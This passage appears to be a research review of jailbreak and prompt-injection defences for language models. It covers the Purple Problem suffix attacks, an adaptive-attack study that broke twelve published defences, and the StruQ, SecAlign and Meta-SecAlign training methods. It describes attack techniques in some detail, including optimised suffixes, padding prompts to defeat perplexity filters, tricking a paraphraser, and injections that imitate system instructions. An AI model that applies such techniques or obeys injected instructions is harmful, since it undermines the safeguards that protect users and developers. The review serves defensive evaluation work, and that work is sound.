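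Too little training is unlikely to explain this. Kim and colleagues kept training well after the reward margin levelled off. They also found that a tenth of the training data was enough for a DSR of 100% on ordinary questions, so any benefit from the rest would not have appeared in that score.

The PPO models did slightly worse than the DPO models on ordinary questions, and shorter suffixes were enough to break them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training well with PPO. A team with more experience or computing power might have found better settings, so the result is weak evidence about PPO in general.

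### Training on attacked prompts

An obvious response is adversarial training, in which the developer adds the attacks to the training data. Researchers had used it with some success to make image classifiers harder to fool. Kim and colleagues optimised 30 suffixes against each DPO model and kept ten for testing. They attached the other 20 at random to half of the training questions, left the other half unchanged, and trained with DPO again. The paper's later version gives the number of training suffixes as 10 in the main text but 20 in the appendix. The first version, *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition* (2024), also gives 20.

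All three models then had a DSR of 100% on test questions with the ten new suffixes. On ordinary questions, Vicuna scored 99.3% and the other two scored 100%. From these results alone, a developer could have reported a complete defence against suffix attacks.

But those ten suffixes came from the same search, against the same models, as the 20 in the training data. The newly trained models had learned to resist that kind of suffix, but when the researchers ran the search again on these models, it found others that worked. The DSR fell to 8.7% for Llama-IT and 0.0% for Vicuna.

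Llama-2-chat was more resistant to attack. Chat models normally receive each message inside a template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's. With the template in place, GCG, handwritten prompts and a combination of the two all failed to make the adversarially trained Llama-2-chat produce either forbidden spelling of the word. It only produced versions with unusual capitalisation, which the definition allows. Without the template, the DSR fell to 7.7%.

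Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the template, but a user of a chat service usually can't. For such a user, the second round of training may have been a real improvement, though a longer search might have succeeded.

### The attacker's costs

Training did increase the computation the attacks needed. The table gives the suffix lengths and numbers of search steps that Kim and colleagues used to break each model.

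| Model | Untrained | PPO | DPO | DPO on attacked prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 50 tokens, 200 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps |
| Vicuna | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 50 tokens, 200 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps |
| Llama-2-chat | 50 tokens, 100 steps | 50 tokens, 200 steps | 200 tokens, 1,500 steps | 300 tokens, 1,000 steps, without the template |

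Each stage of training made the search longer for Llama-IT. For Vicuna, the last stage apparently made it shorter, but the comparison is rough because the DPO step count is an average over 30 suffixes, while the last column is for the single best suffix.

Finding a suffix took about 12 hours on one A100, a graphics processor common in data centres, but a single suffix then worked on nearly every question. One DPO training run took less than an hour on the same processor. Nasr and colleagues think a defence should withstand attacks that use much more computation than this one did.

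Training on more data also meant that the attack needed more steps. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-IT on datasets of increasing size and tracked the attacker's loss, which measures how far the suffix is from producing the target. After the same number of steps, the loss was higher for models trained on more data, but with enough extra steps it still fell to a level at which the DSR is typically 0%. They conclude that an attacker can always search for longer. The experiment supports this for datasets of up to 2,841 questions, but it can't rule out that far larger ones would make the search impractical.

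Attackers without access to the weights might have had a much harder time. The researchers also tried to break the DPO version of Llama-IT with handwritten prompts, but none led it to use the word naturally. The best ones again produced odd capitalisations.

### Questions in French

Adding a suffix of optimised gibberish is an extreme change to a prompt. To test a milder change, Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French and counted how often the answers avoided "violet", the French word for purple.

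| Model | Untrained | PPO | DPO | DPO on attacked prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 17.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 68.1% |
| Vicuna | 23.9% | 89.8% | 99.6% | 24.6% |
| Llama-2-chat | 36.5% | 82.8% | 98.6% | 73.3% |

The first round of DPO carried over very well to French, although all the training was in English. This went further than the ban required, because the ban covered only the English word. The models seem to have learned a broader rule, such as avoiding the colour's name in any language, which would also fit the preference pairs. A model can therefore generalise a ban to another language and still break it when an English question ends in an unfamiliar string.

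After the second round, the French scores dropped, and Vicuna's was almost back to the untrained level. Kim and colleagues suggest that training against one kind of attack can weaken a model's resistance to other changes in the prompt. That may be right, but they also selected the models differently in the two rounds. In the first round, they took the models that scored 100% in English and picked the ones with the highest French scores, whereas they picked the second-round models for their performance on suffixes and ordinary questions.

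The second round also used a much higher $\beta$, 30 instead of the first round's 0.3 or 1. In the first round's trial runs at the highest learning rate, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 left Vicuna's English score at 100% but cut its French score from 99.3% to 62.6%. A high $\beta$ keeps a model close to its reference model, so the effect of $\beta$ in the second round depends on which reference model was used.

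The paper describes the second round as further training of the first-round models. But the example command for adversarial training in the documentation of the researchers' code, *You can't stop a language model from saying purple*, starts from the original Vicuna. If the published runs also started there, the high $\beta$ might explain much of the drop in French. A fair test would train two models with the same settings, one with suffixes in its data and one without.

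### Defences that change or screen the prompt

Kim and colleagues also put defences in front of the DPO models. These could in theory stop a suffix before it does any harm:

- In the paraphrase defence, ChatGPT rewrites each prompt before the model sees it.
- The in-context defence puts four questions about purple before the prompt, each with a refusal as its answer.
- The perplexity filter rejects prompts that a language model finds too improbable.

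In a separate test, the researchers told the models never to output the word. The table shows the DSR for each defence, first against suffixes optimised without that defence in place and then against an attack adapted to it.

| Defence | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 100.0%, then 10.2% | 100.0%, then 37.5% | 99.6%, then 17.9% |
| In-context refusals | 0.0%, then 0.0% | 100.0%, then 6.7% | 1.8%, then 0.0% |
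| Perplexity filter | 100.0%, then 0.0% | 100.0%, then 6.7% | 100.0%, then 24.2% |
| Standing instruction | 0.4%, then 0.0% | 2.8%, then 0.0% | 86.3%, then 0.7% |

Paraphrasing and the perplexity filter looked almost perfect against the existing suffixes. The adapted attacks were simple. For the in-context refusals and the standing instruction, the researchers reran the search with the extra text in place. For the paraphrase defence, they added a request for ChatGPT to copy the suffix unchanged. The request worked on ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing and had not been trained to ignore instructions in the text it was paraphrasing.

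The perplexity filter failed because it relies on an average. The perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A suffix of near-random tokens makes a prompt's perplexity very high, but an attacker can lower it by adding ordinary prose. Suppose a question and its suffix have 120 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 8 per token, so the perplexity is $e^8$, or about 3,000. If the attacker adds 400 tokens of predictable prose with an average of 1.5, the overall average falls to $(120\times8+400\times1.5)/520=3$ and the perplexity to about 20. The filter can then no longer detect the suffix from the average.

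Almost all the padded prompts had a lower perplexity than any ordinary question. Kim and colleagues infer that no filter based on perplexity or length could have stopped this attack. This seems too strong, since a filter that also rejected unusually low perplexity would have caught many of these prompts. But an attacker who knew about the lower limit could add less prose to reach the normal range. A filter that scored short stretches of the prompt separately would be harder to fool this way, but the experiment did not include one.

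### How far the result reaches

Kim and colleagues argue that if training can't reliably enforce a ban this simple, it is unlikely to enforce a subtler one. The argument has some force because the labels were perfect, the developers could try many settings, and nothing prevented them from sacrificing usefulness. Kim and colleagues didn't measure usefulness beyond discarding degenerate models, and the PPO version of Llama-IT gave very short answers. This would have been a serious gap if the defence had succeeded, but here it makes the failure more striking, because the defence failed even though it was free to make the model less helpful.

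But a one-word ban is also unusually easy to break. The attacker knows exactly which output to aim for, and only needs the model to start its answer with one common word. An attacker who wants instructions for a crime needs a long, correct answer, and often can't write that answer in advance to use as a target. A general habit of refusing dangerous requests might also be easier to learn than avoiding a harmless word for no apparent reason. So the experiment shows that training can fail even when the forbidden output is perfectly defined, but its failure rates shouldn't be used as estimates for harmful requests.

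The models and the training were small by current standards. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. With their settings, LoRA trains about 2 million weights for a model of nearly 7 billion. Training all the weights or using a larger model might have made the ban carry over to more prompts, but the researchers didn't test either.

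The paper also did not test whether the optimised suffixes work on models whose weights the attacker can't see. White-box access is realistic for a model that anyone can download, but most users of a commercial chatbot have less access than the attacker in these experiments.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on newer models, although one would take little work because the researchers released their questions, trained models and suffixes. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking with the Purple Problem*, a later workshop version, proposed the ban as a test for other methods.

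Some newer results with the same attack algorithm look much better for the defender. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. When their written reasoning was properly formatted, they had a DSR of 92.79% under GCG, compared with 82.73% for models trained with supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. But this test used harmful requests, so the scores depend on a judge. GCG was also designed for models that answer without reasoning first, and an attack designed for reasoning models might succeed more often.

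The closest parallels are experiments based on Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without saying it. *Don't Say It!* (2026) compares three ways of forbidding words: an instruction in the prompt, a block on the forbidden tokens during generation, and a change to the model's internal representations. It doesn't test them against an attacker, so its results don't show how well any of them would resist one.

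Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, did include attacks. They trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each of which gives hints about its own secret word but never says it. Plain questions never elicited the word, and adversarial prompts written by another model elicited it in 2.4% of attempts. When the attackers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, they got the word in 2.0% of attempts without earlier conversation, but in 57.5% after three turns of the guessing game. As with "purple", the same model could look nearly secure or very insecure depending on the text before its answer.

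In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues added examples of attacks to the training data. Writing the start of the model's answer then worked less well, because the training had strongly suppressed the English word. It worked notably better when they also asked for the word in another language. In the Purple Problem, by contrast, the first round of DPO carried over to French almost completely.

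The two Taboo experiments differ from the Purple Problem in three ways. They used supervised fine-tuning, which didn't directly lower the probability of dispreferred answers containing the word. The model also had to retain information about the word to give useful hints, and the attackers were trying to discover a word they didn't know. The experiments therefore can't show whether PPO or DPO would do better at suppressing a known word in a newer model.

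## What happened to published defences when attackers adapted?

The Purple Problem involved an artificial ban, and the same researchers built and attacked most of its defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero for most of these defences, but in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported ASRs above 90% against most of the twelve.

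### A precedent from image classifiers

This had already happened with image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Top conferences published many defences, but variants of simple, known attacks kept breaking them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave one reason in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018): a defence can hide the gradients that an attack algorithm follows without removing the weakness. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry published *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* in 2020. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits them with establishing that researchers must test a defence against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it.

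Carlini and Tramèr also worked on the twelve-defence study, which argues that researchers were testing language-model defences less rigorously than others had tested image defences a decade earlier. Part of the reason is that strong attacks on text are harder to automate. For images, a gradient algorithm that needs little compute finds attacks better than any human can, so everyone can run the same strong test. Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradient methods for it are slow and need a lot of tuning, and expert humans often beat them. Many researchers therefore relied on fixed lists of old attacks or short runs of standard algorithms.

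### Four kinds of attacker

All the attacks in the study follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by how close they bring the system to the unwanted behaviour, selects the most promising, and uses the results to update how it proposes new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient attacker runs GCG. They used it against only one defence, because they consider such attacks on text unreliable.
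- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that trains with GRPO on its own successes and failures.
- A search attacker has a language model rewrite the better earlier attempts. It sent up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers revise their attempts by hand.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. They don't consider a defence robust if any of the four succeeds.

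### The twelve defences

Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimised to block jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors, separate models that screen text for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

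The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the best automated attack. The static figures come from the standard attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. A dash marks defences tested on other benchmarks. All the AgentDojo figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Kind | Defence | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
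| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 30% | 100% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | – | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Detector | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Detector | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
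| Secret check | Data Sentinel | – | every case |
| Secret check | MELON | 0% | 89% |

Several static ASRs are well above the near-zero rates in the original papers. Spotlighting barely helped Gemini even against the static attack. Combining Spotlighting with Meta-SecAlign gave a static ASR of 1%, but that model's ASR was only 5% without it. A low static ASR may therefore be due more to the underlying model than to the defence. In an extreme case, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence had an ASR of 0% under the static attack and 75% under the search attack.

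PIGuard was the most resistant detector, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. The rate fell just as far with Protect AI, which stopped far fewer attacks. Many successful injections didn't look harmful or like attempts to override the user, so a detector could catch them only by also rejecting more harmless text.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences made models no more robust than no defence. Their Gemini results support this, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. Part of this difference could be due to chance, because the attackers ran only one search per scenario and results vary a lot between runs. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

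### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges drawn from AgentDojo. They wrote text for an agent to read, watched its actions in real time and tried again. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, so they could adapt only to the agent's behaviour. They still produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

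Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge, but their tables show success rates of 0.0% for a few combinations of model and defence. Both can be true only if very rare successes were rounded down to zero.

The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of how well the defences worked. With one Gemini model, it was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, but PromptGuard probably didn't make the model easier to attack. Participants differed in skill and effort, and some may have submitted many poor attempts at a challenge.

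On 29 scenarios that both kinds of attacker tried, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the humans collectively in all of them. The human figure counts a success by any one of up to several hundred people, while the search attack was a single search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than it. The result shows that a crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, but it's weaker evidence that a typical expert outperforms the search attack.

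### Four lessons

The researchers draw four lessons:

- Small static tests can mislead. Public sets of attacks are so limited that a defence can overfit to them, and defences that only report near-zero ASRs on such sets were often among the easiest to break.
- Automated attacks are useful, but surviving them doesn't prove that a defence is robust. A tester can only try hard to break it and fail.
- Human attackers are still effective. The researchers advise companies to tell human testers how the defence works, and academics to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand.
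- Automated judges can be unreliable, partly because an attacker that optimises against a judge can learn to fool it.

The third lesson may hold less well for recent models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a large public competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these attacks are static, since they were not adapted to the newer models, and people who designed new attacks against those models might do better.

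### Does an unlimited budget exaggerate the danger?

Real attackers have limited money and time. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare a model that complies on the first attempt with one that resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. With ten attempts allowed, both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, although the second takes ten times the effort to break. They argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, as in ordinary computer security, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

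Nasr and colleagues' standard for adaptive tests deliberately ignores the resources an attacker needs. They accept, however, that a system can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, where an attack can require more computation than current technology can deliver. They also grant that detectors are useful in practice against unsophisticated attackers.

In their results, successful search attacks on AgentDojo took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. PIGuard raised the median for Gemini from 13 to 46, but needing 46 queries would hardly deter an attacker. This further weakens the objection, because an attacker did not need unlimited resources to break most of these defences.

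I find the attacker's view of the system a better target for criticism than the budget.

The search attacker had access to the detectors' confidence scores and the defended system's response to each attempt. Someone who plants text in a web page usually can't see what a stranger's assistant does with it. They may be able to test attacks on their own copy of the same product, unless the developer hides the scores or blocks repeated attempts.

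The computation needed to break a model is still worth measuring, and it depends on the attack. For Qwen2.5-7B, Ehghaghi and colleagues estimated how much it took to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests. GCG took about 400 trillion operations per request, PAIR 39 trillion and a set of ready-made templates 23 trillion. Breaking the 7B model with GCG took 20 times as much computation as breaking a model a fourteenth of its size, but only 2.8 times as much with templates, which an attacker is free to use instead. Testing 200 requests with templates or PAIR took the researchers half an hour to an hour on one GPU, or at most 18 seconds per request.

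They also tested Tulu 3, an open model, after successive stages of training. Within ten queries, the templates succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after DPO and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. This shows that later preference training can make a model easier to attack, but not that DPO itself lowers resistance, because the stages had different objectives.

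Another objection is that the twelve results aren't comparable, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. They followed each original paper's test set-up and used different attacks, so we can't use the 71% for PIGuard and the 100% for Circuit Breakers to judge which defence is better. This matters less for their main claim that the original tests gave a misleading picture of each defence.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

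Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) come closest to replying on behalf of the defences, and they agree in *SecPO* that adaptive attacks broke Meta-SecAlign. Two of them, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, had helped create both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. A third, Chawin Sitawarin, had worked on StruQ and then on the study that broke it. The team rebuilt the search attack, whose code was not public, and used it to test a new trained defence.

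With up to 800 attempts per scenario, the attack succeeded in 7 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios (8.8%), compared with 78.8% for a model trained with the Meta-SecAlign method and 81.3% for the undefended model. The mean cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. With only seven successes, the 95% confidence interval for the 8.8% success rate is roughly 4% to 17%, and the $34.90 mean is also uncertain. On a separate set of text tasks, the most successful of three adaptive attacks had a 13.3% success rate. Chen and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved and expect that stronger attacks may defeat their model.

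An earlier defence from the same group is a reason for caution, because testing it against a single kind of attacker made it look far stronger than it was. In August 2026, *SecOPD* (2026) reported an ASR of 9.0% under a reinforcement-learning attacker, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Two months later, the SecPO team's search attack succeeded 86.7% of the time against a model trained the same way. The search attacker had up to 800 attempts per example, while the reinforcement-learning attacker had only ten after its training, so the budget may explain part of the gap. The testers had also switched off the model's written reasoning, although SecOPD is meant for models that reason.

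Google's models have improved as well. Kurakin and colleagues attacked several of them in 100 scenarios, with the filters around the models switched off. In each scenario, the attacker tried to make the model take a random action unrelated to the user's request. These actions were mostly harmless, so a success shows that the model followed the wrong instruction, but not that it would have done something dangerous. Weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within the limit of 320.

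Even the 34% may be too low, because the attacker in those tests worked from a fixed collection of strategies, whereas a real attacker would learn from one target to the next. Against the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon succeeded in 66% of scenarios with a fixed collection and in 95% when it could build its own from earlier successes.

Other tests in 2026 found smaller gaps between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defences on a small Qwen model. Averaged across the defences, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. In *CounterSteer* (2026), an adaptive attack succeeded 16.0% of the time against a model trained with DPO to resist injections and 67.3% of the time against the undefended version. That attacker had only six rounds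 to improve its attempts, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would fare against a more persistent one.

No trained defence in these tests stopped every adaptive attack. The best ones did much better than those of 2025, but their own developers tested them, and outside attackers may find weaknesses the developers missed.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to protect secrets against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a filter outside the model, written in ordinary program code, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such filtering is easy when the developer knows exactly which secrets to look for. Other systems restrict which actions an agent can take, whatever the model decides. Nasr and colleagues left out some of these because the team's attacks could not succeed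 in most of the chosen scenarios, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such defences had so far been tested only against fixed attacks. Meta, which makes PromptGuard, recommends limiting what agents can do until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

### What a credible adaptive test requires

When a defence is tested, the attacker should know how it works. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without that knowledge and in 95% with it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) applies this rule to every defence it tests, and it reports that the budget did not allow an adaptive test of one defence.

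Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker only if they optimise the attack again for that defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines its attacks separately for each defence and carries nothing over between searches. Calling a test adaptive isn't enough to show that a defence is robust. For example, the developers of JBShield, a jailbreak detector, reported an attack success rate of 0% under adaptive attacks but gave few details of the attack and released no code for it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found that standard GCG also failed against the detector, and therefore introduced a new attack designed around the detector's scores.

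Evaluators should also state the attack budget, preferably with results at several budgets. For Argon, stopping at 150 attempts would have missed more than half of the successes. A large budget no longer has to be expensive. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their full test, with 800 attempts in each of 80 scenarios, at under $200 when cheaper models do the attacking and judging.

Defences should be tested against more than one kind of attacker, since the search attack exposed a weakness in SecOPD that the reinforcement learning attack did not reveal. Human testers are worth adding where possible, and they should have as much information about the defence as the automated attackers have.

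Finally, people should check apparent successes by hand. Nasr and colleagues checked all of theirs, after one automated attacker had learned to raise its score without breaking the defence. Chen and colleagues read 1,024 answers and found that the benchmark's official rule, which searches for a particular word, had wrongly counted 67 of them as successful attacks. Often the word appeared only inside a longer one, such as "cat" in "indicate". Their own rule, which required nine verdicts from three judge models to agree, made no errors on the same answers.

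## Can preference training make a model ignore injected instructions?

Meta-SecAlign, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, uses DPO to teach a model to ignore instructions hidden in its input data. It grew out of StruQ and SecAlign, two earlier defences by overlapping teams at UC Berkeley and Meta. Together they show that preference training can stop simple injections almost completely but has so far done much worse against attackers who adapt.

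### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection works because trusted instructions and untrusted data reach the model in one prompt. StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts the data in a separate part of the prompt between reserved markers. The software that builds the prompt must keep attackers from putting these markers into the data.

The model then has to learn what the markers mean. StruQ inserts instructions into the data portion of ordinary training examples and fine-tunes the model to answer the user while ignoring the inserted instructions. The loss is the usual supervised one, $-\log p(y_w\mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt with the injection and $y_w$ is the answer to the user's instruction.

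Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, kept the markers but trained with DPO. They built preference pairs from a public dataset of instructions and answers. One of their examples works like this:

1. Take an example that has an instruction, some data and an answer. The instruction is to write a Python function for a task, the data describe the task (checking whether a number is prime), and the answer is the function.
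2. Pick a second example at random. It asks whether dinosaurs exist, and its answer is that they are extinct.
3. Add the question about dinosaurs to the end of the first example's data. This is the injection.
4. Make the Python function the preferred answer and the statement about dinosaurs the dispreferred one.

Most of the pairs (90%) were built this way. In the other 10%, the injected text also imitates a finished answer, so that its instruction looks like the start of a new task.

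The rule is simple enough that a program can label the pairs by joining strings, so nobody has to rate any answers. The preferred answer is also a useful reply to the user, so the model can't do well by refusing everything. But the method only works if the application can distinguish trusted text from untrusted text, and it doesn't address jailbreaks.

### Why train against the bad answer?

For an image classifier with a few labels, making the right label more likely is almost the same as making the wrong ones less likely. But a language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has $V^L$ possible answers of length $L$, so raising the probability of one has little effect on most of the others, including the answer the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues think this is why StruQ and similar defences failed more than half the time against some optimised attacks. DPO, by contrast, shows the model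 the bad answer as well as the good one.

The SecAlign paper compared the StruQ and SecAlign losses on Llama-7B. StruQ lowered the average log probability of the dispreferred answers to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without affecting that of the preferred answers. So there was no sign of the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found in refusal training. This may be because the two answers in a SecAlign pair respond to different questions, while many of the refusal-training pairs were two similar refusals.

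The gap between −140 and −300 matters little in practice, because a log probability of −140 is already a probability of about $10^{-61}$, and neither model would ever give that exact answer. A model could obey the same injection in many other ways, and an attacker can change the prompt, so tests with actual attacks are better evidence.

### The original test

The researchers ran these tests on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using only the 208 examples that include data. At the end of the data, they added an instruction to print a specific word, and they counted an attack as successful only if the reply began with that word. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the best of three hand-written attacks and the best of three optimised ones.

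| Model | Attacks | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Hand-written | 59% | 2% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Optimised | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Hand-written | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Optimised | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign did not make the models less helpful. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the Llama model's answers to an older model's 85.4% of the time before SecAlign training and 85.9% after it. With StruQ, the figure was 80.8%.

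With 208 examples, an ASR of 8% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 13%. The definition of success is a bigger source of uncertainty. An attack counts as successful only if the reply begins with the set word, so a reply that answers the user first and then obeys the injection counts as a successful defence. The researchers also tried counting the word anywhere in the reply, and SecAlign's ASR stayed at 1% or below, but they reported this only for hand-written attacks.

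They also tested the Llama model on SEP, a benchmark with about 9,100 different injections. SecAlign's ASR was 6.5% when the injection came at the end of the data, as in training, and 11.0% when it came at the beginning. StruQ's ASRs were lower, at 0.1% and 2.1%. But a judge preferred StruQ's answers to the undefended model's only 18.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for SecAlign's, where 50% would mean equal quality.

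### How strong were the optimised attacks?

The optimised attacks were a fair test of whether the training generalised, because SecAlign's training data contained only two simple kinds of injection and none of these attacks. Besides GCG, the researchers used AdvPrompter, which trains another language model to write suffixes, and NeuralExec, which looks for one piece of text that can be placed around many different injections to make them work. They ran all three on the model after its defensive training, with full access to its weights and prompt format.

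But all three were existing algorithms, and the researchers did not redesign them to exploit weaknesses in SecAlign. GCG made so little progress against SecAlign that its final loss was higher than its starting loss against StruQ. That could mean the model was very robust, or that GCG was bad at searching this particular model, as with the image-classifier defences that hid their gradients. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) later reported a white-box attack that used knowledge of the models' architecture and succeeded more than half the time against both instruction-tuned SecAlign models.

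### AgentDojo and the problem with SecAlign

Injections are most dangerous for agents, which can act on them. AgentDojo combines 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 949 test cases. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted, even if it then finishes the user's task. The standard static attack wraps every goal in the same text.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B. The resulting model completed only 6.2% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended version. Its attack success rate was 0%, but a model that completes so few tasks is also unlikely to carry out injected instructions.

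The researchers traced the problem to the position of the injections. SecAlign had always placed them at the end of the data, so the preference pairs were consistent with two rules, "ignore instructions in the data" and "ignore the last instruction", and the model had partly learned the second. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after the developer's general instructions, and the model sometimes ignored the request and returned nothing.

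### What Meta-SecAlign changed

Meta-SecAlign puts 45% of the injections at the beginning of the data and 45% at the end. The other 10% have to stay at the end because they imitate a finished answer. This change in placement raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%.

The 84.5% also depended on who wrote the training answers. SecAlign took its answers from an old dataset, so DPO was partly teaching the model to write like an older model. In Meta-SecAlign, the undefended model writes both answers. The preferred answer is its response to the user's prompt without the injection, and the dispreferred answer is its response to the injected instruction alone. The model doesn't need to be secure to do this, because it never gets the two instructions together.

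With the old answers and random positions, the model completed only 15.5% of the tasks. Training on GPT-5's answers raised this to 57.7%, but the attack success rate on SEP was then 36.2%, compared with 4.0% for the model's own answers. GPT-5's answers were better written but made the defence worse, presumably because DPO partly trained the model to copy their style.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on models with 4 billion to 109 billion parameters and released two of them. The table shows some results for Llama-3.3-70B.

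| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.7% | 65.4% | 67.6% |
| Instruction following (AlpacaEval2) | 44.2% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web-navigation tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo ASR, static attack | 14.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Across eight measures of usefulness, the largest loss was 2.7 percentage points. The big gain on AgentDojo is probably specific to this Llama model, which before training often failed to produce a valid tool call or got stuck repeating calls. On Qwen3.6-27B, the share of tasks completed fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

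### The retest

The defence's published attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo was about 2%, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with their adaptive search. The 5% in the earlier table comes from their own run of the static attack. Against StruQ, their reinforcement-learning attacker added text before the data and got the model to print the target word in every case they tested.

Many of the successful texts imitated system-level instructions. The models were supposed to follow or ignore instructions based on where they appeared in the prompt, but official-sounding wording could still affect which ones they followed.

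The 2% and 96% figures come from rather different tests. The static attack used one fixed text in each of the 949 cases, while the search could make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 cases. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the original test ran the model at temperature 0, where sending the same text again should almost always give the same result. Still, comparing defended and undefended models under the same search is more informative. Chen and colleagues did this in the *SecPO* tests, and the attack succeeded almost as often against the model with Meta-SecAlign's training as against the undefended one.

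Another team found a similar gap with the smaller Meta-SecAlign model in *PISmith* (2026). Static attacks rarely worked on any of 13 benchmarks, but an attacker model trained on only 100 examples nearly always succeeded within ten tries.

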